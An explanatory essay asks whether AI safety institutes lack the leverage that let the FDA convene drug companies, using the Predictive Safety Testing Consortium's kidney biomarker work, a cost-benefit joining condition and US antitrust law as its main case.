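# Whether AI Safety Institutes Lack the Leverage That Made the FDA an Effective Convener

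## What is the claim about the FDA and the AI safety institutes?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. Starting in 2006, it also helped rival drug companies share some of their methods for testing whether drugs are safe. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, and the earliest date from 2023. Part of their job is to get government and industry to work together on safety. One explanation for the FDA's success is that drug companies cooperated because the agency had power over their products. If that is right, the institutes are poorly equipped to repeat it, since hardly any of them can keep an AI model off the market.

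### FDA approval

The company that wants to sell a drug does the testing, and the FDA does little of its own. The company starts with laboratory and animal studies, which show how the compound works and whether people are likely to tolerate it, and then runs trials in people. It sends the results to the FDA, where physicians, statisticians, chemists and other scientists review the data and the proposed label. According to the FDA's *Development & Approval Process*, the agency approves a drug when this review establishes that the health benefits outweigh the known risks for the intended patients. The agency generally expects two well-designed clinical trials, to guard against a chance result, but may accept a single convincing trial for a rare disease. It aims to act on a standard application within 10 months.

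The FDA has gatekeeping power, the legal authority to keep a product off the market until the regulator is satisfied. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, traces much of the FDA's strength to this power. It argues that the agency's leverage peaks just before a drug goes on sale and drops sharply afterwards, when the FDA has to rely on penalties and recalls. Companies stay careful even then, partly because they will need the agency's approval for their next drug. This matters to the argument about cooperation because a firm that expects to file applications for decades has a lasting interest in which tests the agency trusts.

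### Precompetitive research and the reluctance to share

Precompetitive research is work whose results rivals can share without giving up the products they compete on. The law professors Contreras and Vertinsky (2016) describe it in *Pre-Competition* as early-stage work on tools or data that belong to no particular product and benefit a whole industry. Safety tests are a natural candidate. Suppose ten companies each have their own urine test for early kidney damage in laboratory rats. None of them makes money from the test itself, and all would gain from knowing which works best.

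Drug companies may still keep their tests and data to themselves. They treat what they learn while developing a drug as confidential, and toxicity results can show a competitor which compounds a firm has tried and why it dropped them. In 2008 a group of industry safety scientists realised that their employers together held more good unpublished data on toxicity in animals than anyone else, according to *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology*, an introduction to the European project that tried to get companies to share these data. A successor project received donated data faster, but *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* ranks legal barriers as the biggest difficulty for companies that share such data.

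Companies may also be tempted to wait. Barrett (2023), in *The Precompetitive Space for Drug or Vaccine Development*, observes that waiting for an existing group to find a solution can look free of risk, though he thinks bystanders lose more than they imagine. Antitrust law, the American name for competition law, can also discourage cooperation. It restricts agreements between competitors, and a meeting where rivals share information can look like the start of one. Contreras and Vertinsky cite an Institute of Medicine study that listed antitrust concerns as an obstacle alongside privacy and conflicts of interest.

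The claim about the FDA rests on a case in which companies overcame this reluctance. In March 2006, the agency and the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a young Arizona nonprofit, announced the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium (PSTC). Through it, Pfizer, Merck, Novartis and other drug companies agreed to share their in-house safety tests and try out one another's (Drug Discovery Online, *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, 2006). The consortium's first results were new kidney-safety tests, and C-Path later announced that the FDA and its European counterpart had accepted them.

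### AI safety institutes and frontier models

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate the most capable models before their release, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one, a Commerce Department centre referred to here as the US institute, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

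The institutes' main subject is the frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting contracts. Legislators need a more precise definition than "most capable". Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, cite California's Senate Bill 53, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as the most capable models advance.

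*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the institutes' work into three kinds: research and testing, standards, and cooperation between governments, industry and society. The testing is the best documented. In May 2026 the US institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before the public can use them. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the standards agency that housed it. Developers often handed over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that testers could assess the models' underlying capabilities. Any changes companies made as a result were voluntary.

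This differs greatly from the 2006 consortium, because a company can give a government laboratory access to its model without telling its competitors anything. The NIST announcement credits the US institute with convening only one standing group, the TRAINS Taskforce, which consists of experts from different government agencies. Testing is useful, but the comparison with the FDA is about whether an institute can get rival developers to pool what they know about making and checking safe models.

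### Three powers that often get run together

People who say that the FDA had "leverage" may mean any of three powers. Different bodies can hold these powers, and the case for or against the AI safety institutes depends on which of them made the FDA an effective convener.

One is the power to approve a product, which is gatekeeping power as defined above.

Another is the FDA's power to accept a kind of evidence, by announcing that it will rely on a particular measurement in its decisions, whichever company submits it. Under its accelerated approval route, a company may show an effect on a stand-in measure that predicts a real benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients do better. For tools like the kidney tests, the agency has a formal procedure called qualification, in which it confirms that a tool is valid for a stated use in drug development. A company that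 has helped to qualify a test can then use it with much less fear that a reviewer will dismiss it. Before the consortium, the tests that each company had developed for itself were "of limited value" to the FDA, in the words of the 2006 announcement, because no independent party had validated them.

The last is the power to call a meeting and have people come. Barrett describes a convener as a neutral third party who finds out whether a collaboration is feasible and helps define it. This requires trust and some standing, but not legal authority. C-Path, which could not approve anything, offered what its president called "neutral ground" and collected the companies' results for submission to the FDA. The FDA advised the consortium but did not join it.

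In the leading example, a nonprofit called the meeting and a regulator accepted the evidence. The two were linked, because a drug company cares whether the FDA qualifies a kidney test only as long as it needs the FDA's approval for a drug. An AI safety institute therefore may not need gatekeeping power of its own. It might be enough for its tests to count in a decision that somebody else makes and that companies care about. At present, very little depends on the institutes' tests.

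Neutrality is a separate problem that more legal power would not solve. PBS News reported in November 2026 that officials at the US institute had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Companies might reasonably wonder where the information they share would end up, though a direct connection to the White House could also give the institute's views more weight with them.

### The claim in four parts

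With those distinctions in place, the claim comes apart into four statements, any of which could be false while the others are true:

1. The FDA's power gave drug companies a reason to cooperate on safety testing.
2. The FDA's involvement gave them antitrust comfort, meaning confidence that working with rivals would not bring a competition-law case.
3. AI safety institutes lack power of this kind.
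4. Other tools could do the same job for them.

The statement about incentives has some support from people who were involved. Woosley, Myers and Goodsaid (2010), in *The Critical Path Institute's Approach to Precompetitive Sharing and Advancing Regulatory Science*, write that the drug industry showed no willingness to share data or knowledge until 2004, when the FDA launched its Critical Path Initiative, a programme to modernise drug development. Raymond Woosley was C-Path's president when the consortium began, so this is an organiser's account of his own project. It is also a before-and-after comparison, and gatekeeping power alone does not easily explain the change, because the FDA had already been approving drugs for decades. The difference was in how the agency used its position, for example by offering to accept jointly tested methods, and perhaps the rising cost of developing drugs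 mattered too. Woosley and colleagues also mention computer-chip makers among the industries that had already built successful collaborations of this type, and chip makers don't need a regulator's approval to sell a chip. Gatekeeping power is therefore not a general requirement for cooperation between rivals, though the drug industry may have needed it.

The FDA's involvement may have made drug companies feel safer from antitrust law without protecting them. Contreras and Vertinsky found that drug companies and government agencies increasingly behave as though the law gives precompetitive work a safe harbour, but they could find no American antitrust statute, regulation, agency guidance or court decision that even recognises the term. Feeling safer may have been enough to bring firms together, but for an AI safety institute to have the same effect, AI companies and their lawyers would have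 to feel safer too.

The statement that the institutes lack such power seems the easiest to confirm. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that the early British, American and Japanese institutes cannot make a company pause a release or punish it for going ahead. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and concluded that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in their sample without power to act on its findings. The European Union is the main exception, because its AI Office has regulatory powers.

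The US government restricted AI model releases in 2026, which complicates this part of the claim because a government may have powers that its institute lacks. Officials were also debating the FDA comparison that year. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying a process under which models would be released once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The executive order that followed asked only for a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release, as the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues describe in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. By September David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, was telling a G20 session that an "FDA for AI" would be a disaster because drugs can take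 years to win approval while AI companies release new models every two months, according to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026). A government can thus reject the FDA model in principle and still hold up particular releases. Deciding whether that amounts to gatekeeping power, and whether it helps the US institute bring companies together, requires a closer look at what officials did.

The main candidates to substitute for the FDA's gatekeeping power are voluntary testing agreements, government purchasing, technical standards and licensing. The test for each is whether it gives a developer a reason to share safety methods with its rivals, which is harder than getting the developer to let a government laboratory try out a model. Government purchasing could supply a decision that companies care about, and technical standards could supply an accepted kind of evidence. Licensing differs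 from the others because it would give the institutes gatekeeping power itself, so anyone who proposes it has already conceded that they need something like the FDA's authority.

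## How did FDA power lead rival drug companies to share safety data?

The consortium's first results were tests for kidney damage, an area where the standard methods served drug companies badly. Before giving a new drug to people, a company tests it on animals and checks their organs for harm. For decades the FDA and the European Medicines Agency required companies to submit two blood tests of kidney function, according to Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results*. The tests measure creatinine and blood urea nitrogen (BUN), waste products that build up when the kidneys fail to clear them.

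Blood tests of kidney function can look normal when the tissue is already injured, because kidneys have spare capacity. *Accelerating the Development of Biomarkers for Drug Safety* (2009), the Institute of Medicine's summary of a workshop held the year before, explains how this affected drug development. Pathologists can see early damage in a rat by examining slices of its kidney under a microscope, but doctors do not routinely take kidney biopsies from trial volunteers. A company that found kidney damage in its rats therefore had no good way to watch for the same damage in people, and it might drop the drug. Some of those drugs were probably safe, since only 40 to 60 percent of harmful findings in animals predict harm in human trials. Merck ranked kidney injury second, after liver damage, among the causes of drugs failing in development.

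### Why a private test was worth little

By 2006 several drug companies had more sensitive tests of their own, based on safety biomarkers. These are measurable signs, such as a protein in urine, that a drug is harming an organ. Regulators did not accept such tests as proof of safety, partly because they lacked independent validation. Another reason, according to C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, was that companies often used different methods and regulators were unsure which to prefer.

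A company could still argue for its test in a single drug application. *Industry, FDA Discuss Benefits of Data Sharing in Biomarker Development* (Mezher, 2016) explains that the company then has to show that the marker is valid for that use and pay for all the evidence itself, at a time when it would rather talk to the FDA about the drug. The Institute of Medicine found that companies had few incentives to add unproven markers to the studies they submit to regulators, and many reasons not to. According to the Institute, Frank Sistare, a Merck scientist who co-chaired the consortium's kidney group, gave one reason at the workshop. He said the rules on which early data a company must hand over were unclear, and companies avoided generating useful data for fear that regulators would use them to slow a drug.

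The FDA's gatekeeping power made an accepted test valuable, because every developer had to satisfy the agency about kidney safety. It also made an unaccepted test risky to run, because a puzzling result could delay a drug, while a reassuring one would not count in the drug's favor.

Qualification removed part of that risk. *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity* (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009), the FDA's own assessment of the kidney tests, criticizes the older route as inefficient and unreliable, because a marker became acceptable only slowly, as scientists published on it and came to agree. Under qualification, the agency tells applicants that a marker must provide better information than existing markers, or at least different information, and that they must check it against a widely accepted standard such as microscope examination of the tissue. Federico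 Goodsaid, an FDA official, told an industry meeting that all of the agency's clinical divisions would then accept the marker, according to Pink Sheet's *Moving Biomarkers To General Acceptance*.

### How the companies pooled their tests

The Flinn Foundation's *C-Path chooses new director, members for drug safety consortium* (2006) lists eight original members: Bristol-Myers Squibb, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Novartis, Pfizer, Roche and Schering-Plough. The March 2006 announcement named the same eight, although it referred to "five" large drug companies. Drug Discovery Online reported that, in return for the members' work on one another's tests, the FDA promised to base its guidelines for choosing safety tests on the methods it found reliable.

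Seven more members joined by November 2006, among them Amgen, AstraZeneca and Eli Lilly. The consortium had 16 drug companies when the FDA announced the kidney decision in 2008, and 18 corporate members in 2011, according to *C-Path And The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (Camercon, 2011). By then it had working groups on the kidney, liver, muscle, blood vessels, enlargement of the heart and cancer. Most of the growth came before the FDA had accepted anything, so companies were joining for the prospect of acceptance, and perhaps also because they did not want their competitors to settle the matter without them.

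The members had to agree on who would own the results. They could patent safety-testing methods from the collaboration but had to give the other members access to them, according to Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners*. Without such a rule, a company that helped improve a rival's test might later have had to buy a licence for it. The compromise kept some reward for inventors, but Liza Vertinsky argues in *Patents, Partnerships, and the Pre-Competitive Collaboration Myth in Pharmaceutical Innovation* that patents make it harder for drug partnerships to keep sharing knowledge.

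### The seven kidney tests

The consortium considered 22 kidney markers but submitted only seven, because it had too little data on many of the others. Merck and Novartis had identified and tested these markers before sharing their findings with the other members. Scientists from about a dozen companies helped prepare the submission, but only three organizations ran the experiments. The European Medicines Agency's *Final Conclusions on the Pilot Joint EMEA/FDA VXDS Experience* (2009) reports 20 rat studies by Merck, 19 by Novartis and four by the FDA.

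In a typical study, the scientists gave groups of about six rats a substance known to harm the kidneys, such as the cancer drug cisplatin or the antibiotic gentamicin. They measured the new markers in the rats' urine and the two old ones in their blood, then killed the animals and graded the damage to the kidney tissue from 0 to 5. They scored each marker on how well it separated injured rats from uninjured ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

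Novartis had data on 739 rats. Creatinine scored 0.72 and BUN 0.75 at detecting damage to the tubules, the fine tubes that process the fluid filtered from the blood. Two of the new markers did better. KIM-1, a protein that appears in urine after kidney injury, scored 0.89, and clusterin scored 0.85. The gap was wider for damage to the filters, where creatinine scored 0.55, barely better than chance, and the new marker cystatin C scored 0.90. However, only 41 of the rats had filter damage, so that comparison rests on much less evidence.

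The review took several rounds. The consortium sent the FDA its first package in June 2007 and eight supplements by the end of November, many of them in reply to questions. Reviewers wanted results for individual animals and proof that metals or blood in the urine would not distort the measurements. Two of their objections affected how good the new tests appeared to be:

- The companies preferred to leave out rats that had received a toxic substance but whose kidneys looked normal. They argued that a positive urine test in such a rat might be an early warning of damage that the microscope had missed. The reviewers saw no adequate evidence of this, so they kept the rats in and counted those results as false alarms.
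- The pathologists who graded the kidneys knew which rats had received which dose, and this could have influenced their judgement. The reviewers suggested that Merck and Novartis exchange slides and grade each other's. The consortium instead asked a pathologist at SRI International, a research institute, to re-read 256 slides. He worked for neither company, although SRI was a founding partner of C-Path.

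An application from a single company could have met the same objections, but pooling let the FDA look at KIM-1 in three sets of studies and see similar results from Merck and Novartis. The pooling was still more limited than the founders had planned. KIM-1 was the only new marker that more than one of the three laboratories measured, and Merck and Novartis did not test the same urine samples to check that their measurements agreed.

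The FDA also did more than advise the companies. Its own laboratories supplied four of the studies, and its reviewers then judged the package that contained them. This probably helped the companies learn what the agency wanted, but it also made the FDA less detached than it would be when reviewing an ordinary application.

In a letter of 14 April to the consortium's leaders at Novartis, Merck and C-Path, the FDA (2008) accepted all seven markers for detecting sudden drug-induced kidney damage in rats: KIM-1, albumin, total protein, β2-microglobulin, cystatin C, clusterin and trefoil factor-3. Companies could use them voluntarily alongside the older tests, but not for routine monitoring of people. The European agency's scientific committee reached a parallel decision the same month and published its final version in January 2009. The consortium had sent both agencies a single application and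 met their scientists jointly, under a framework they created in 2004, but each agency made its own decision. Japan's regulator later qualified the same seven tests.

The European agency openly acknowledged weaknesses in the evidence. The companies had often collected their data retrospectively, and the pathologists had graded only one slice of one kidney from each animal. The studies also did not show clearly how the markers rose and fell as an injury developed and healed, which a doctor needs to know to monitor a patient. The regulators therefore gave the companies limited permission.

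Companies did not have to run the new tests, but any company that did had to submit the results to the FDA. A more sensitive test could raise concerns about a drug that would have passed the old ones. Qualification gave companies a reason to run the tests by making the results easier to interpret, but it did not remove that risk.

### From rats to human trials

A test for people would be more valuable than the rat tests. When the FDA announced its decision on the rat tests, Janet Woodcock, the director of its drug centre, said that sensitive human tests could one day allow the agency to approve powerful drugs it was turning down because of kidney damage. Doctors could watch patients closely and stop the drug at the first sign of harm.

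In 2018 the FDA qualified a safety biomarker for use in human trials for the first time. The consortium had submitted the data jointly with the Biomarkers Consortium of the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a nonprofit that supports the US government's medical research agency. The biomarker combines measurements of six urine proteins into one result, and three of them, KIM-1, clusterin and cystatin C, were among the seven rat markers. This composite changes before kidney damage becomes irreversible and earlier than traditional measures do, according to *Biomarkers in osteoarthritis*, a review that treats the composite as a precedent for other diseases.

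The permission is again narrow. Companies may use the measure in first-stage trials with healthy volunteers when they have reason to worry about the kidneys, and only alongside the standard tests. It applies to groups of volunteers who received the same dose, so a doctor cannot rely on it to decide whether a particular person is in danger. Within those limits, any developer can cite it in an application "without the need to resubmit the biomarker information", as the FDA put it.

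The FDA has since qualified a liver marker, an enzyme called glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH). Doctors have long checked for liver damage by measuring two other enzymes, ALT and AST, but muscle contains them too. In a patient with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys muscle, a high reading may have nothing to do with the liver. GLDH is found mainly in the liver, with only traces in muscle, so it can help companies testing drugs in these patients tell whether the liver is damaged. Companies must use it together with the standard liver tests.

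C-Path says the members shared data from more than 90 laboratory and animal studies and more than ten clinical studies to win these decisions and a number of "letters of support". In these letters, a regulator encourages companies to study a marker further without yet vouching for it. The consortium has received them for markers of muscle, blood vessel and pancreas damage, among others. The letters are a weaker reward than qualification, but they give members an official sign that the work is going in the right direction, which matters when the final decision may be ten years away.

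### When does a company gain by joining?

A company that considers joining has to compare what it might gain from official acceptance with what it gives up. The joining condition puts this in symbols. A company gains by joining when

Δp × V > C + S + L

where:

- Δp is the rise in the chance of official acceptance if this company joins. If the chance is p₁ with the company and p₀ without it, then Δp = p₁ − p₀.
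- V is the value of acceptance to the company, for instance from drugs that it can keep developing because it now has a way to monitor their side effects.
- C is the cost of taking part, including staff time and laboratory work.
- S is the value of the secrets that the company loses to its competitors.
- L is the expected cost of legal trouble, chiefly from antitrust law.

The left-hand side is an average over possible outcomes, so the condition assumes that the company is not very averse to risk. Nobody has measured these quantities for the consortium, so this example uses invented numbers to show how they fit together. Suppose that joining costs a company $10 million, made up of $4 million in staff and laboratory work, $5 million in lost secrets and $1 million in expected legal trouble. The table shows what the same company would do in three situations.

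| Invented situation | Chance of acceptance if it joins (p₁) | Chance if it stays out (p₀) | Value of acceptance (V) | Expected gain (Δp × V) | Decision at a cost of $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator has a procedure for accepting tests, and its approval decisions depend on them | 60% | 20% | $50 million | $20 million | Joins |
| The regulator shows little interest in new tests | 10% | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | Stays out |
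| The regulator accepts tests, but little depends on its opinion | 60% | 20% | $5 million | $2 million | Stays out |

The company, its tests and its costs are the same in every row. When acceptance is worth $50 million, the company joins only if membership raises the chance of acceptance by more than 20 percentage points.

The FDA's power over approval made V large, and its qualification procedure and repeated advice made joint work more likely to succeed. Either effect alone might not have made the gain large enough. In the second row, the regulator has as much power over the company's products as in the first, but does not use it to reward shared evidence.

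Other parties made it easier for companies to share data. The patent rule reduced what a member lost by disclosing a method. C-Path organised the work, and public bodies paid for a good part of it. By the time of the 2006 announcement, the institute had received more than $11 million from the State of Arizona, local governments, foundations and other donors. C-Path later reported in a presentation that 54 percent of its funding, about $19.4 million, came from the FDA and its parent department. That money supports all of C-Path's projects, so the figures don't show how much the kidney work cost the members. The funding also gave the FDA a second kind of influence, separate from its power to approve drugs.

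### Why not wait for the others to pay?

The main difficulty with this account is that the FDA gives the reward to everybody. Once it has qualified a kidney test, companies that never joined the consortium can use the test in their own applications, just as members can. Economists call this the free-rider problem. When people can benefit from something without contributing to it, each is tempted to leave the work to others, and too few may contribute to produce it.

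This problem affects Δp in the joining condition. Suppose the other members in the first row of the table already have nearly all the data they need, so the chance of acceptance is 60 percent if the company joins and 50 percent if it does not. Acceptance is still worth $50 million to the company, but joining raises the chance by only 10 percentage points. Membership is therefore worth $5 million, half of what joining costs. The company does better by staying out, but if enough companies do the same, the chance of acceptance falls for all of them.

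Merck and Novartis had less reason to leave the work to others, because little could happen without them. Only Merck's studies covered albumin and trefoil factor-3, and only Novartis's covered clusterin, total protein, cystatin C and β2-microglobulin. Without either company, the consortium would have lost at least two of its seven markers, along with much of the evidence on KIM-1. Two companies with good data and a strong interest in the result can thus carry a project that benefits the whole industry. It is harder to explain why the other members took part, since they contributed less to the kidney submission and could have expected it to go ahead without them.

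Their membership makes more sense if joining brought them something that outsiders did not get. Call the value of these benefits M. The company then joins when

Δp × V + M > C + S + L

In the example, membership raises the chance of acceptance by only ten percentage points, so M has to exceed $5 million. The consortium offered several things that could count towards M.

One benefit of membership was access to methods. The patent rule gave members, but not outsiders, the right to use what other members had patented within the collaboration. The FDA's qualification of KIM-1 meant that the agency would consider an outsider's KIM-1 results, but it did not give the outsider a laboratory method or a licence.

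Members also had a head start because they could work with the kidney findings while the review was still going on. Other companies learned of the decision in 2008, but the consortium's ten papers on the seven markers did not appear until May 2010, according to C-Path's *Critical Path Institute’s Predictive Safety Testing Consortium Announces Special Issue* (2010). A two-year delay can matter to a company that has to decide now whether to abandon a drug.

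Members could also influence which tests the FDA considered. The consortium reduced 22 markers to seven, and the FDA tied its recommendation to the test conditions the consortium had submitted. A member whose method was in the package could keep using it, while an outsider that preferred a different marker, or measured the same one differently, would have had to make its own case. This advantage matters most to a company that has already invested in a particular test.

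Finally, members learned how regulators think. Over several meetings in the summer and autumn of 2007, they found out why the FDA distrusted a pathologist who knew which rats had received the drug. Outsiders can read the conclusion in the published decision, but they missed those discussions, which are particularly useful to a company that intends to submit its own marker.

Sharing can also save money directly. At a 2016 workshop of the consortium, Ed Bowen of Pfizer described a planned trial for which another company had agreed to share data on some of its patients. Pfizer could halve the comparison group, finish five months sooner and save $1 million in patient costs, and it saved another $7 million by dropping a separate study, Mezher reported. None of this required the FDA to qualify a biomarker. If such benefits were large enough, M alone could exceed the costs, and companies would cooperate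 without a regulator's help. But Bowen said data sharing had historically been a "very scary thing" for drug companies, so the savings had evidently not been enough to persuade most of them earlier.

Participants in the 2008 workshop disagreed about how strong the incentives were. Alastair Wood asked why anyone should need an incentive to join a partnership that produced drugs faster and at lower cost. William Mattes, the consortium's director, said that companies reward work on their own compounds more than joint projects that are not directly related to a product. Sistare wanted the government to offer more, such as lower FDA fees or longer market exclusivity for companies that submitted important safety markers. He said this six months after the FDA had accepted his own group's tests. The prospect of qualification had been enough to get Merck to contribute, but he did not think it was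 enough for the industry.

European figures support Mattes. *Biomarkers in Medicines Development* counts 77 requests to the European Medicines Agency between 2008 and 2020 to qualify a biomarker or advise on qualifying one. Companies made 36 of these requests, 20 of which concerned a particular drug programme of their own. A company will often pay for the evidence its own drug needs, but no single company has the same reason to pay for a test that would help every drug, which gives a consortium a role.

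Membership has since shrunk. C-Path's page on the consortium now lists five companies, including Roche and Genentech, which belong to the same group. Free-riding could explain this, but so could mergers or a loss of interest after the kidney work. Sarepta, one of the remaining members, develops drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the disease for which GLDH is especially useful. It would have had more to lose than most companies by waiting for somebody else to prove that the marker works.

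A drug company may be tempted to wait for others to get a test qualified, because everyone can then use it, but a company that sells the test earns money from that use. In May 2026 C-Path launched a coalition of firms that develop alternatives to animal testing, including small laboratory models of human organs, and named qualification as one of its aims (*Critical Path Institute Launches New Approach Methodologies Developer Coalition*, 2026).

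## Did the FDA's involvement protect companies from antitrust law?

The FDA gave the PSTC's members practical reassurance about antitrust law but no legal protection, and they probably did not need more. Legal protection requires a court to dismiss a case against a company, while reassurance makes a lawsuit less likely and easier to defend against. A regulator can use either to lower L, the term in the joining condition for the legal trouble that a company expects from working with its rivals.

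### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, dates from 1890 and bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the courts read the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains how they decide what is unreasonable. Judges treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets and, usually, restrict output as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' motives. They assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the facts to decide whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

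The benefits used to justify an agreement must be benefits to competition, which makes an agreement hard to defend on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional society that forbade its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Court answered that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable.

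Sharing kidney tests is much easier to defend under antitrust law. The companies still competed to discover and sell drugs, and better tests could help all of them bring more drugs to market.

The FDA has no authority to stop anyone from bringing an antitrust case. The Justice Department can bring criminal and civil cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can also sue, as can private companies and individuals, who bring most antitrust suits. A private plaintiff who wins normally collects three times the proven loss, plus legal fees.

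### What a joint venture gains by filing a notice

A simple formula for the legal-risk term shows which parts of it a statute can change:

L = q × (F + w × m × H)

where:

- q is the chance that somebody sues.
- F is the cost of defending the case.
- w is the chance that the company loses.
- H is the loss that the plaintiffs prove.
- m is the number by which the court multiplies that loss, normally 3.

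Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 2.5 percent, F is $10 million, w is 10 percent and H is $100 million. Then L = 0.025 × (10 + 0.1 × 3 × 100) = $1 million, the figure in the earlier example of a company deciding whether to join. The formula leaves out criminal penalties and the plaintiffs' legal fees.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lowers the antitrust risk of joint research. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to encourage such research, extended it to joint production in 1993, and added bodies that write technical standards in 2004. Under the act, courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason. A venture can also limit its damages by filing a notice with the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing its agreement, naming the parties and stating the venture's nature and objectives. A successful plaintiff then recovers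 only the actual loss, with interest and legal fees, for conduct that the notice covers. The government publishes a summary of the notice. The Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025), for a defence-industry consortium, appeared six weeks after the consortium filed.

In the example, filing lowers m from 3 to 1 and L from $1 million to $500,000. It doesn't change the cost of defending a case, so a company that mainly fears years in court benefits less.

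The act does not cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales unless the joint research reasonably requires them. It also generally does not cover agreements that restrict the members' other research. The act could therefore cover rival AI companies that jointly develop a test, but almost certainly not an agreement among them to slow down their own work.

Companies do not need a regulator's approval to file under the act, and AI developers can use it just as drug companies can. This part of their antitrust protection therefore never depended on the FDA.

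### Can an official's approval excuse an agreement?

Two Supreme Court cases mark the extremes of how far government involvement protects companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), major oil companies had agreed to buy surplus gasoline in the Midwest to keep its price from falling. The practice grew out of a New Deal programme in which the government had encouraged the industry to stabilise prices, and the companies argued that federal officials had known of their purchases and gone along with them. The Court upheld the convictions. It held that even if government employees had "winked at" the buying, the companies gained no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal way to obtain it and they had not used it.

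*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) went the other way. Investors accused ten investment banks of conspiring over the sale of shares in newly listed companies, for example by making buyers promise to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Court found that securities law ruled out the antitrust claims. It relied on four considerations:

- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, had legal authority to supervise the conduct in question.
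- The SEC actually used that authority.
- Antitrust courts might have given the banks instructions that conflicted with the SEC's.
- The conduct lay at the heart of the market that securities law regulates.

The PSTC was far from meeting this test. The FDA had authority over drugs and the evidence companies submitted, but none to supervise agreements between drug companies. It did not require anyone to join the PSTC, and it asked for nothing that antitrust law might forbid, so a company could easily obey both the FDA and antitrust law. Like the oil companies, PSTC members could not have used the agency's advice to block a competitor's antitrust suit.

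The oil companies had no defence without immunity because they had conspired over prices, which is illegal per se. The drug companies, however, had compared laboratory methods, and under the rule of reason the FDA's interest in the results would have been good evidence that the project had a legitimate purpose.

The same reasoning applies to a meeting called by an AI safety institute. The argument for antitrust protection is weaker there, because the US institute does not supervise the AI industry under any statute comparable to securities law, and its testing agreements are voluntary. Its invitation would not protect the companies that accepted it, and the legality of the meeting would depend on what they agreed there.

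### How the consortium kept its legal risk low

The FDA's backing did not settle the antitrust question for the companies. Jill Wechsler, the Washington correspondent of the trade magazine *Pharmaceutical Executive*, reported in 2006 that "dozens of lawyers" had to define a precompetitive area in which the members could work together without breaking antitrust law. The law recognises no such area, so the lawyers had to set its limits by contract.

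The members limited their work to their methods for particular safety tests. Because the kidney studies mostly used substances already known to be toxic, a company could contribute its results without revealing which new drugs it was working on.

According to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, such exchanges carry more antitrust risk when the information is strategic rather than routine, current rather than historical, and tied to a particular company rather than combined and anonymous. The kidney data did fairly well on these criteria. They had little to do with pricing or product plans, and many were old, but they were not anonymous, because the FDA could tell Merck's studies from Novartis's.

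A neutral host such as C-Path helps because it can keep a meeting to its agenda and pass on only what other participants need to see, but its involvement alone does not make an exchange lawful. Agri Stats, which gathered data from rival meat processors and sold reports back to them, was also an intermediary, and the Justice Department and several states sued it. In May 2026 they reached a proposed settlement, which WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement In Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) treats as a guide to how enforcers assess information exchanges.

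The consortium's dealings with the FDA carried less antitrust risk. In a 1961 case about railroads that lobbied against truckers, the Supreme Court held that rivals may petition the government together without violating the Sherman Act. The joint application to the FDA, which was the purpose of the project, was therefore probably the safest thing the companies did.

Similar groups still work this way, without claiming that a regulator protects them. The *Anti-Trust Statement* (2024) of PACT, a consortium that studies digital methods for running clinical trials, commits members to complying strictly with antitrust law, publishing their findings, and speaking up if a discussion seems doubtful.

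The drug companies could also take reassurance from the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC published in April 2000, which were in force when the PSTC began in 2006. A company's lawyers could check the plan against these guidelines without consulting the FDA.

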